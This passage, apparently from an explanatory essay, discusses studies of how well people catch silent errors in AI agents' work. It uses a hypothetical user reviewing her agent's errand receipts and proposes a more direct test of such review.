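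Almost everyone in these studies was a programmer or worked for a technology company, and knowledge of the subject helped. Among Dissanayake's participants, self-rated Python beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, so the exact figures are uncertain.

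Ana may know nothing about programming, but she knows best what she wanted. If the receipt shows her request beside the result, she can see without any training that two scarves is one more than she asked for. She would find mistakes harder to spot if her agent chose an insurance policy or filled in a tax form. The developers tended to trust their agents in unfamiliar areas, and she might well do the same.

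Ana would probably also be less alert than the participants. They knew their job was to judge the agent's work, and in the controlled tests between half and two thirds of that work was wrong. Ana's agent may get dozens of errands right in a row, and she will be reading about them on her phone between other things. In routine review at home, she may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did, even if her agent's errors are easier to recognise.

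The tasks also differed, since the last two Magentic-UI studies used questions with right and wrong answers and the eye-tracking study used code. None of these experiments asked people to review an agent's purchases, emails and edits in their own accounts. A more direct test would give people receipts for errands they had requested, include a duplicate order and a deleted line without warning them, and count how many of these errors they found while they could still undo them.
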